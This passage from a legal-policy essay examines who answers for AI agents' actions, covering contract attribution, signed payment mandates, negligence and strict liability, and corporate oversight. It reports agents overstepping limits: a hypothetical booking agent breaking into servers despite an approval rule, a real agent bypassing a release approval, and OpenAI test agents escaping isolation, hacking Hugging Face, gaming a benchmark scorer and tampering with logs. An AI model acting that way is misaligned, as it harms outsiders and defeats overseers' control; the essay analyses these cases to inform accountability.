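The Model Law applies to computer systems, deterministic or not, that can act "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". It bars anyone from denying a contract's validity solely because no person reviewed it. Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree how to attribute a system's actions. If they haven't, the law attributes an action to the person who used the system to perform it, even if the outcome was unexpected.

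The guide describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality, so Air Canada's argument would fail here too. To identify the user, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. The retailer fits all three descriptions, so the $400 promise is attributed to it and not to the software company, even though nobody at the retailer knew about the promise.

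Attribution establishes whose promise it was, but other law determines the consequences. The Model Law also does not cover any claim the retailer may have against the software company.

Article 8, which states can leave out, offers a way to escape unexpected actions. The other party can't rely on an action if two conditions hold:

1. The party whose system acted could not reasonably have expected the action.
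2. The other party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected.

The retailer would probably fail both tests in the television case. Language models are known to make promises they shouldn't, and a retailer that lets one write to customers without checking its offers should expect some offers to exceed the cap. The test concerns what the retailer could reasonably have expected, so it wouldn't help the manager to say she never read the software company's warnings. The customer had no reason to suspect that $400 was too much for a $400 television.

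If the agent promises $4,000, the customer should realise that something has gone wrong, which satisfies the second condition. But if the software company had warned that the agent sometimes misplaces a decimal point, the retailer could have expected the error, so the first condition fails. These two conditions alone would then give the retailer no protection. But the second paragraph of Article 8 preserves the ordinary law, including the rules on mistake, which in many places would stop the customer from accepting an offer that she knew was an error.

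The Model Law doesn't settle the disagreement between Mance and the majority in *Quoine*. UNCITRAL considered a rule on what a person knows or intends when a system acts for them, perhaps one based on the system's design and the circumstances in which the person put it into operation, but left the question to judges. Two parties whose automated systems trade with each other overnight could therefore still dispute what either should have known at the time.

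Article 10 is the simplest provision and perhaps the most useful for ordinary customers. Unless the law provides otherwise, a party can't escape the consequences of breaking a rule solely because it used an automated system. If the refund agent refuses a legally required refund for a faulty kettle, the retailer has still broken the law.

### Limits that a customer signs

The customer with the television could not have known about the $150 cap. Payment companies face the opposite problem when a customer sends her own agent to shop, because the seller needs to know what she has allowed the agent to buy. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, notes that current payment systems assume a person is present at checkout. They offer little support for delegating authority to software or proving what a user intended.

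The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google developed, is meant to supply that proof with signed "mandates". Suppose a customer asks a shopping agent to buy a kettle by Friday for no more than $90, and she will be away from her screen when it makes the purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* would handle the purchase roughly as follows.

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment, which contain her limits.
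2. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, shows her the limits, and she signs. The mandates name the agent's cryptographic key, so that other agents can't use them, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
3. The agent chooses a kettle, and the shop signs a checkout that states what it is selling.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that checkout. A cryptographic fingerprint ties them to it, so nobody can change the order afterwards without leaving evidence.
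5. The shop checks the order against her limits, and the company that supplies her payment details checks the payment. Both must use ordinary deterministic code for this, even if they use AI elsewhere.

If the kettle costs $110, the check fails and the purchase shouldn't go through. The signed limit is therefore much stronger protection than the retailer's cap on its refund agent. The shop has seen the limit and must apply it under the protocol, so it couldn't plausibly claim it believed the agent had authority to spend more. The customer has written down a goal and a boundary, and a program separate from the agent tests whether to proceed.

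If everything verifies, the mandates and receipts are good evidence of what she approved and what the agent bought, but they don't show how well she understood what she was approving. The agent drafts the limits from its interpretation of her request. If she asked for "a kettle like my old one" and the screen shows "kettle, maximum $90", she may sign without noticing that it leaves out the likeness to her old kettle. The protocol also allows an approved agent provider to sign a mandate instead of the user. The provider's signature proves that a company vouched for the purchase, which is weaker evidence of what she wanted.

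A purchase can also stay within every limit and still be a poor one. If the agent pays $89 for a kettle that another shop sells for $60, the mandate shows that she allowed the price, but not whether the agent looked for a better one or whether its provider had some reason to prefer that shop. The mandate also doesn't show that the shop was willing to deal with an agent, a question Amazon has raised in its lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose software shops for its users.

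Some of the protection also depends on the agent following the rules. The specification treats an agent as a potential attacker, yet it currently relies on the shopping agent to determine which of the customer's limits apply to a checkout and need to be shown to the seller. It also forbids the agent to present the same open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, which is meant to prevent several purchases on one authorisation, such as three kettles at $90 each. But this rule is addressed to the agent, so the customer may have to hope that the company supplying her payment details counts the purchases.

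AP2 does not cover how disputes are handled, including how long companies must keep the records. When the customer complains about the $89 kettle, the mandate will help establish the facts, but the card's rules, the shop's terms and consumer law will determine who pays.

The scheme was still at an early stage in late July 2026, when Lumar's *AP2*, a software vendor's reference page, described adoption as "early pilots". Google had given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance and released version 0.2, which added purchases without a person present. Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, reported the donation in April and observed that it would also help Google stay deeply involved in the field. Two of the alliance's working groups are continuing to develop the standard, according to AP2's website.

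The retailer could use the same idea for its refund agent without any cryptography. The agent could discuss any claim, but separate software would issue the offer, with a reference number, only after checking it against the cap. A sentence in the chat window would tell customers that a refund is final only once they have that number. The notice would have to be easy to see. Otherwise, a customer who had paid a courier, relying on what the agent said, would have a good argument that nobody had warned her.

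## Harm to outsiders when a system exceeds its limits

A notice in the chat window or a signed mandate protects only people who deal with the agent. An agent can also harm people who have no contract to rely on and have never heard of the company behind it, either by breaking a limit its principal set or by doing something nobody had thought to forbid. If the principal's instructions were sensible, it isn't obvious that holding the principal responsible for those instructions would help the victims.

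### The class-booking agent

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), works through a hypothetical case of this kind. IMDA, a government body, had convened more than 20 members of the country's legal community, including employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta.

Company Y supplies Alice with a personal assistant agent that operates a web browser for her. She keeps her phone number and card details, with a payment limit, in a document on cloud provider Z's servers. With each new task, she tells the agent to ask permission before any sensitive or high-impact action, such as making a purchase. One day she asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight.

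At midnight, Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent can't open the document. It breaks into Z's servers to get the data. The break-in causes Z more downtime, costs it money, and exposes other customers' documents. Some of those customers later lose money to identity theft. In its written reasoning, the agent had labeled the break-in a high-impact action on which it would normally consult Alice, but Alice was asleep and the class might fill up.

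Alice had set a goal, a spending boundary and a proceed-condition, and the agent appears to have recognised that the condition applied and gone ahead anyway. She hadn't told it not to break into servers, but hardly anyone would think to. She also hadn't specified what it should do if she didn't answer, though most people would take silence to mean "wait". IMDA's group heard of a real agent that faced the same situation. It had fixed a bug in a company's code and needed the head of engineering to approve the release. He was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a way around the approval.

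Alice can easily justify the direction she gave. To recover their losses under negligence law, Z and its customers have to show that somebody owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable type of loss.

### Duty and breach

In Singapore, a duty of care requires foreseeable harm and "proximity", a sufficiently close and direct relationship, and courts also consider wider policy. IMDA's group agreed that harm was foreseeable in a general sense but had doubts about proximity. Y has never dealt with Z, and if Y owes Z a duty, it may owe one to everyone whose computers its agents could reach.

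Some members answered that control can create closeness between a company and its agent's potential victims, because a company that decides how an agent works should have those people in mind. This is persuasive, since a carmaker isn't excused because it has never met the pedestrians its cars might hit or because there are so many of them. But courts in many countries are warier of claims for purely financial losses than of claims for injuries, because financial losses can spread so widely.

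Under Y's terms, users remain responsible for the agent's actions, and the group thought that such a disclaimer might limit Y's duty or prevent one from arising. It could limit what Y owes Alice, who accepted the terms, but it is hard to see why it should reduce what Y owes Z, which never saw them.

To assess breach, the group looked at what each party could control.

| Party | What it controlled | What reasonable care might have required |
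|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training and general safeguards | Training the model to follow instructions, guarding against illegal acts, disclosing remaining weaknesses |
| Toolmaker | The software that clicks and types in the browser | Perhaps blocking sites known to be harmful, though the tool itself worked properly |
| Company Y | The assembled agent and its approval features | Testing whether it obeys users, adding limits if it doesn't, giving users a way to oversee it |
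| Alice | Her instructions and any monitoring | Whatever a "reasonable non-technical user" would do |
| Cloud provider Z | Its own security | Industry-standard protection, which it had |

Alice has probably done enough, because if she had to stay up to watch the agent, she might as well have booked the class herself. The table also helps show who should have forbidden the break-in. A ban on illegal acts is the same for every user, so it makes sense to expect it from the model developer and Y, but only Alice can decide how much she is willing to pay for a class.

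If Alice had sent a human employee who broke in, she might have been liable even if she wasn't at fault, because employers are generally liable for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work. Employers can sometimes avoid liability by showing that the employee had gone off on a "frolic of his own". Dickinson Wright notes that an American company can't use that defence for software, because a leading statement of agency law treats a program as its user's instrument. Z may still be unable to hold Alice liable, because people aren't automatically liable for everything their tools do. For example, a driver whose brakes fail without warning may not have been negligent.

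IMDA's group accepted that the break-in could have happened even if everyone listed in the table had taken reasonable care, because safeguards on general-purpose agents remain imperfect. In that case, under negligence law, Z and its customers would bear their own losses.

### Causation and foreseeability

Even if Alice's instructions had been careless, that might have made no difference, because the agent's written reasoning suggests it would have disregarded better ones too. But the group warned that such reasoning may not accurately reflect how a model reached its decision.

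To win against Y, Z would have to show that better testing or tighter limits would have prevented the break-in. The evidence is in training data, logs and code that belong to the companies it is suing. Some members considered this an ordinary difficulty that courts already know how to handle. Others thought proving this was close to impossible, partly because nobody can say definitively how much training data would have been enough.

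Courts usually consider whether a reasonable person could have foreseen the type of harm, not the exact way it came about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 British case cited in IMDA's paper, workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and the explosion burned him badly. He won because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

The group applied this to a company whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company might not have foreseen theft, but it could foresee financial losses from bad trading, and some members thought that was enough. This defines a "type" of harm very broadly, since it groups trading losses to the company's clients with theft from strangers. How the harm was described mattered in the same way for the care-home robot that injured a resident.

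The class-booking case is even harder, because breaking into a server is arguably an abnormal escalation from booking a class. Some members replied that unpredictable behavior was itself foreseeable, since everyone knows agents behave unpredictably. But expecting something unexpected is not the same as foreseeing a particular type of harm, and the group concluded that foreseeability would probably remain a problem.

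The paper came out in May 2026. Events that summer made it much harder for a company like Y to claim that nobody could have imagined an agent breaking into another company's servers to complete a task.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with some of their safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype never intended for release.

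The agents were assigned to do well on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour, and published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents found a way to cheat on the whole benchmark within four hours, then spent days trying to get its scorer to accept the cheating. They also tried to tamper with logs. According to METR's figures, as reported by Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), more than 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 carried out the attack.

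OpenAI gave its agents a goal and a boundary, and they crossed the boundary to get a high score. The score was only a measure of what the company wanted to know. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company concluded this was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

OpenAI is in a weaker position than any of the companies in the class-booking case. It built the models, ran them and gave them their task, so it has no vendor or customer to blame. It also had notice, since the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed, and failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI therefore can't easily argue that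 the type of harm was unforeseeable, although warnings look clearer in hindsight and this evidence is not a court finding of negligence.

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack publicly, on 16 July. It said it had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not yet know whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI identified the agents as its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The company promised a technical report, and OpenAI (2026) said its internal review was overseen by its Safety and Security Committee.

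In Bovens's terms, the METR and Redwood researchers could question OpenAI and pass judgement, but could not impose consequences. They said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report noted otherwise. METR later called for deeper independent investigations. According to The Decoder, these would cover what safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. Most of these questions concern how OpenAI directed the agents, and METR thinks answering them fully could take weeks or months.

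Other outsiders may have been affected. Dickinson Wright reports that agents targeted an Australian government website containing health information, and that independent researchers linked OpenAI's agents to a May attack on RubyGems, a software registry. OpenAI said it was investigating the RubyGems attack and had notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' activity. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a report on a 30 September Senate hearing, notes a senator's concern that nothing requires companies to report rogue models. Outsiders who can't identify an agent's owner don't know whom to ask for an explanation.

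### Hacking without intent

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intentional or knowing conduct. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face on purpose, prosecutors would have an obvious suspect, but it seems that no person at OpenAI decided to break into anything. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the hearing, said that existing law struggles with hacking that no human intended. Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, strongly believed there was no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, though someone can break in deliberately for a harmless reason.

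*Amazon v. Perplexity* shows how awkwardly the statute fits agents. Perplexity makes a browser whose AI assistant can shop for its users. Amazon told the company to keep its AI products off the Amazon store, then sued when it didn't. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the order because Amazon was unlikely to win. At oral argument, one judge had asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to Stockopedia.

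The decision depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information from it, with losses of at least $5,000 in a year. The statute applies to "whoever" does this. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person", so the assistant couldn't have accessed anything in the legal sense. It held that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity hadn't.

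The court also relied on how the software worked, so its reasoning is narrower than a rule that whoever gives the instruction answers for the action. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the user's browser communicated with Amazon, while Perplexity's servers only received screenshots and sent back navigation instructions. The result could be different if a provider's own servers made the connection, or if an agent acted without a specific instruction or got around technical barriers.

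The court also applied the rule of lenity, which resolves doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary people to criminal charges for using a shopping assistant. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, as McCarthy stresses in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). Eric Goldman's blog published the analysis with a comment questioning where the ruling leaves users, who may still face claims under Amazon's terms of service. On 10 September, the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling stands while the case continues.

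The court's reasoning could leave nobody guilty if applied to the class-booking agent. If the agent ran in Alice's browser, she would have accessed Z's servers, but she didn't intend to. Y wouldn't have accessed them, and the agent isn't a person. This is a responsibility gap in criminal law, but it may be the right result for Alice, because punishing her would condemn her for something she didn't choose and had tried to prevent.

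OpenAI's agents acted from its own research environment, with no outside user, so the company would find it much harder to argue that someone else had gained access. Intent remains the obstacle to holding it liable. A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has brought a civil suit under California's computer-access statute, arguing that OpenAI can't escape the consequences by saying that "an AI did it". OpenAI is contesting the claim.

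### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill that would change what prosecutors have to prove. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop violations. The bill had not become law by early November.

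The test for developers fits the principle well, because it depends on what a company knew about its system and what limits it set. It would cover much of what people have criticised in OpenAI's conduct. But it is severe for a criminal law, since "had reason to know" describes carelessness, and Murphy has said that company heads could face prison. A civil court can order a careless company to pay without treating anyone as a criminal.

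The test for operators is less clear. MeriTalk's summary applies the word "recklessly" to the agent. Recklessness normally means consciously taking an unjustified risk, so a court might have to decide whether software had done that, which brings back the problem the bill is meant to solve. If the word applies to the operator, the court would instead decide whether a person ran the agent despite a known danger. Alice knowingly ran an agent, so if "operator" includes ordinary users, only the second reading clearly protects her.

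### Strict liability and the defence of autonomy

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents defendants in civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault. Y could not tell a Californian court that its agent had acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in. For a claimant in Z's position, that argument may have much the same effect as the one the law rules out.

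Strict liability would go further, because the claimant wouldn't have to prove fault. IMDA's group considered the version in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), where a reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine. Under that rule, a landowner who brings something dangerous onto his land can be liable if it escapes, however careful he was. Some members saw a useful analogy with agents that behave unexpectedly, while others hesitated to call agents dangerous things. The comparison fits the Hugging Face case better than the Alice case, because OpenAI had deliberately gathered powerful hacking abilities behind a barrier and they escaped.

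Product liability is a more modern form. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will cover damage from defective AI systems that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to show that the system was defective, but not that its maker was careless. An assistant that breaks into a server to book a class looks defective. But the directive would do little for the victims in this case. It compensates only individuals, so Z couldn't use it, and it covers injuries, damaged property and lost or corrupted personal data, but not purely financial losses such as those from identity theft.

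IMDA's group also discussed a broader scheme in which a claimant could sue the model developer, the system provider or the deployer. One of them would pay first and then recover shares from the others. Victims would not have to argue about whose mistake it was, but the companies might spend years doing so. Members worried about unlimited liability and suggested capping it or limiting the scheme to high-risk uses.

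They also raised the problem of moral hazard, arguing that a company gains nothing by being careful if it has to pay however careful it was. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* concludes that the incentive to test properly would disappear.

Strict liability gives Y good reason to test as long as testing prevents accidents. Suppose each break-in costs outsiders $500,000 and Y can expect two a year. Testing for $300,000 a year would cut this to one every two years. Under strict liability, Y expects to pay $1 million a year without the testing and $550,000 with it. Under a negligence rule, if the testing is all that reasonable care requires, Y pays only the $300,000 for testing, and outsiders bear the remaining $250,000 a year in expected losses.

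The argument applies more strongly to users. A user who knows that Y will always pay may give Y's agent careless instructions, so it makes sense for users to stay liable for their own negligence.

### Dogs and their owners

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, propose a model based on medieval English animal law. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* explains that they sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for them.

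| | Accountable owner | No accountable owner |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot. The owner fixes mistakes and compensates people. | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have modified. People largely tolerate it. |
| Higher risk | Pit bull: software that prioritises emergency patients. Regulators watch it closely, and its owner can be liable. | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents. Regulation keeps them away from anything dangerous. |

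Weinstock wants high-risk systems to carry digital "dog tags" that identify their owner and permissions. Hugging Face would then have known at once whose agents it was dealing with, provided the agents couldn't remove the tags. For agents that nobody can trace, he suggests legal liability like a corporation's, along with insurance pools or compensation funds.

Harvard Magazine seems mistaken in describing the Hugging Face attack as one version of the wolf scenario, because the agents had an owner, which identified itself within days and could afford to pay. They were closer to a pit bull that had got over the fence. If losing control of its agents were enough to excuse a company, the companies with the weakest safeguards would have the strongest excuse.

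The law on real dogs offers a more useful rule. Traditionally, English and American courts held an owner strictly liable for a bite if he already knew the dog was dangerous. Many American states now impose liability for the first bite too. Under the traditional rule, OpenAI's warning signs would count heavily against it, while Alice, whose agent had never done anything like this, would owe nothing.

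The comparison with dogs is less helpful for deciding who the owner is. A breeder can't control a dog after selling it, but a model developer may be able to change an agent's behaviour overnight, which Alice can't do. If "owner" means the person who gives the agent its daily tasks, the dog model puts the burden on the person least able to reduce the danger.

### What each rule costs the innocent principal

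Fault liability fits the principle most closely, because a court has to ask what direction people gave and whether it was good enough. Alice owes no damages, though she may have to pay a lawyer to show that she was careful. This protection disadvantages the victims, who have to prove somebody's carelessness from records they don't control and recover nothing if everyone was careful.

Strict liability compensates outsiders regardless of what direction anyone gave the system. Its cost to an innocent principal depends on who the principal is. In the earlier example, it would cost Y an extra $250,000 a year, or $1.25 per subscriber if Y had 200,000 subscribers. If the law instead made Alice strictly liable, a single night could cost her $500,000. It would also add very little safety, since she had already taken the precautions available to her.

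It is probably best to hold companies that supply agents or use them in business strictly liable to outsiders, and to hold people like Alice liable only when they are at fault. The companies profit from the agents, can insure themselves, and can spread the cost of accidents that nobody could have prevented. Smaller businesses might need a cap on what they owe. The refund retailer, for example, could be ruined by a break-in that originated in a model it could not inspect, though it should be able to recover its payment from the software company if that company was at fault.

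Strict answerability requires an explanation even if the victims are paid, and requiring payment regardless of fault may make an honest one easier to get. Under a fault rule, every warning sign that OpenAI admits it missed is evidence against it, so its lawyers have reason to advise silence. A company that must pay either way has less to lose by describing what it knew in May.

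## Named people inside a company

A company can tell outsiders what it knew only if people inside it can say who decided what. Suppose the kettle customer's lawyer asks the retailer why it wanted to cut refund spending by 10%. The finance department found the figure in the annual budget. The budget team had copied it from a slide the software company showed at a sales meeting, and the employee who arranged that meeting has since left. A court can still make the retailer pay, because an organisation can answer for a collective outcome. But nobody at the retailer can defend the number or feels entitled to change it, so the agent will keep working towards it.

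Naming a person to answer for an AI system may mean very little. Baum and colleagues distinguish a role that a person actually carries out from one that is "merely formally assigned". To carry out the role, she needs the authority to change the system's goals, boundaries and proceed-conditions, since otherwise she can explain a bad limit but not replace it. She needs information about what the system did, detailed enough to tell good results from bad ones. She also needs enough working hours to read that information and a chance to act before the damage is done.

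### Three candidates for the refund agent

In a large retailer, an executive might set the 10% target, a manager write the limits, and an employee monitor the agent on a dashboard. Baum and colleagues use Sheridan's description of how people supervise machines, in which the supervisor plans the task, teaches the computer the plan, monitors its work, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. In this example, the executive plans, the manager teaches and the employee monitors, but the retailer may never have decided who intervenes or learns.

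The executive can change the target whenever he likes. His monthly report shows how much the company saved but not how. He could easily ask for the share of claims refused and the number of refusals that employees later reversed, so not knowing is a poor excuse. If he never asks, he has to explain both the 10% target and why he was content not to know how the agent met it.

The manager can rewrite the limits in an afternoon and read any refusal she wants. She needs only two and a half hours a week to read 50 randomly chosen refusals at three minutes each, and if one refusal in 20 is wrongful, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. But she lacks authority over the target. If fair limits put a 10% saving out of reach, she can either treat customers worse or miss the target, which her bonus may depend on. She needs to be able to tell the executive that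 the target is unattainable and to suspend the agent until he responds.

The employee who monitors the dashboard may see a problem first, but he can do the least about it. If the agent refuses 300 claims a day, he could read about 160 in an eight-hour shift, provided he did nothing else and the dashboard showed him individual claims rather than totals. He can't change the agent's target or limits. A company that makes him "responsible for oversight" has put him in a moral crumple zone, meaning he will take the blame for other people's decisions.

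He could still answer for a narrower decision, which is when to stop all refusals. The retailer could give him a button that stops them, a written rule for when to press it, and a promise that nobody will punish him for false alarms. If he didn't press it when the rule required, it would then be fair to ask him why.

That leaves the choice to let refusals go out unread. Each of the three might assume that one of the others made it.

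### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Stock-market firms faced these problems long before anyone sold AI agents. Knight Capital was an American broker whose trading made up about a tenth of the volume in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in one of its automated systems cost it more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what happened.

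Knight's system split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter this function used to detect when an order was complete, without retesting the function. In July 2012, Knight installed new software that reused the old function's switch. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work.

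On 1 August, customer orders that reached the eighth server set off the old function. The function had no working counter, so it kept sending orders long after it had filled the originals. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it hadn't meant to sell. It eventually lost roughly $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. Its orders also hurt other investors by moving prices, by more than 10% in 37 of the stocks.

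Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades collected, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times the limit.

People at Knight also had some of the information they needed. Before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that identified an error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior employees saw the positions growing. Their monitoring screen showed the positions without the limits, so viewers had to remember them. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy.

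Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers tried to repair this one while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers run the old function too. Somebody at Knight could presumably have cut the connection within minutes, but nobody had decided in advance who should do so and when. The system was trading so fast that even a thorough hourly check by a person would have come too late.

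Knight's staff had to understand and stop software that acted much faster than they could, so the case helps show what the people around an automated system need. It helps little with predicting a system that learns, because Knight's software followed fixed instructions.

### What the market access rule asks of people

Knight had broken the SEC's market access rule, which covers brokers with direct access to exchanges. The rule, *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a broker to set limits on its total exposure in advance and have controls designed to reject any order that would exceed them. The controls must also reject apparent duplicates and orders of an unreasonable price or size. Having somebody watch a screen doesn't satisfy these requirements. The refund retailer would meet a similar standard if its payment software blocked every transfer that would exceed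 a daily ceiling.

The rule requires the limits to be "appropriate" and the broker to keep a written description of its controls, but it doesn't require a record of who chose each limit or why. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must then certify that they comply with the rule and that the review took place.

A chief executive has plenty of authority and can demand any information, but has probably set none of the limits and has little time to study them. American law also relies on named executives for company accounts. Since 2002, the SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* has required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify that they are responsible for their companies' internal controls.

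The rule is stricter about delegation and requires a broker to keep the controls under its own "direct and exclusive control". The broker may assign some regulatory checks by contract to a customer that is also a registered broker and is better placed to do them, but the first broker keeps overall responsibility. If this rule applied to refunds, a retailer that let its software supplier manage the fraud threshold would be in a similar position.

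Other rules apply more directly to the people who write the instructions. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guidance page from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists a notice on registering people who design, develop or significantly modify trading algorithms. Registration lets the regulator know whom to ask about a limit, but doesn't require anyone to justify it.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime ties the duty to a named person's job. Financial firms must give regulators a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. Regulators can act against a manager personally if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This fits the refund executive's case better than an annual signature would, because he would have to show what he did about the risk. It would be unfair to a manager whose statement covered an AI agent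 she had no power to change.

In the Knight case, the SEC charged only the company. Without admitting or denying the findings, the company paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant (SEC, 2013). Requiring a chief executive to sign something doesn't guarantee that the executive will personally face the consequences.

### Guidance for companies that use agents

Singapore launched IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May. Compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

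Under the framework's suggested division of work, leaders set the goals, the permitted uses and the rules for escalating problems. Product teams design, test and monitor the agent, security teams protect it, and users follow the company's policies and report faults. This is sensible, but it mostly assigns duties to groups, and a group can forget who chose a figure, as the retailer's finance department did. One of the framework's case studies is more precise. At PwC Singapore, an agent system that drafts reports has a "use case owner", who remains accountable for its responsible use and for making sure people oversee it properly.

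IMDA also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that people shouldn't be able to give an agent greater permissions than they have themselves. A manager who can approve refunds of only up to $500 on her own couldn't let the agent pay $1,000. If supervisors are unreachable, the system should refuse the action by default. This would have stopped the class-booking agent from breaking into a server while its user slept.

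The framework is less precise about what people answer for. It states that deploying organisations and "the humans who oversee them remain accountable for the agents' actions". Read literally, this makes the employee at the dashboard accountable for 300 refusals a day under limits he didn't write.

McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* separates accountability for deploying an agent from accountability for building and tuning it. McKinsey expects the two to merge as agents work more independently. That could suit a small business where one person does both jobs. At the retailer, it could make the manager answer for the executive's target as well as her own limits. McKinsey also imagines one manager with a small team directing hundreds of agents. If each agent required two and a half hours of reading a week, the time the refund manager spends, a manager who did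 nothing else in a 40-hour week could check 16.

Experts disagree about how much of this is new. In a panel survey by MIT Sloan Management Review, 69% thought that holding AI agents accountable requires new management approaches, and 25% disagreed. The Knight case partly supports both sides. Automatic limits, second checks and a rule for when to disconnect are old ideas that would help the retailer. But software can test a numerical trading limit, while "never refuse a lawful refund" requires judgement in each case, so the retailer also has to sample the agent's decisions.

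On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as one page of voluntary commitments. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks whether the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The committee receives reports from all of them and must ensure that the company fixes any problems.

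The board committee is the accord's most promising part, because it has authority over management and doesn't rely on management alone for information. But the accord assigns duties to bodies rather than named people, and no executive has to certify anything. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common auditor or testing method, so each company has considerable freedom to decide what counts as a pass.

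The accord's standard for controls is also incomplete. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord as saying that controls should ensure that the technology "behaves as intended". A refund agent that wore down honest customers to meet a savings target might meet that standard, and an auditor who tested only for intended behavior wouldn't ask who chose the target or why. The accord covers companies that train and deploy the most advanced models, so it wouldn't apply to a retailer using that agent.

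### When the paperwork is in order

A sceptic could say that all this will just produce paperwork, which Knight already had. By August 2012, it had a written description of its controls, written supervisory procedures and periodic reviews. Its chief executive had signed a certificate in March, after eight senior employees had signed supporting ones. The SEC found that all of them believed the firm complied with the rule.

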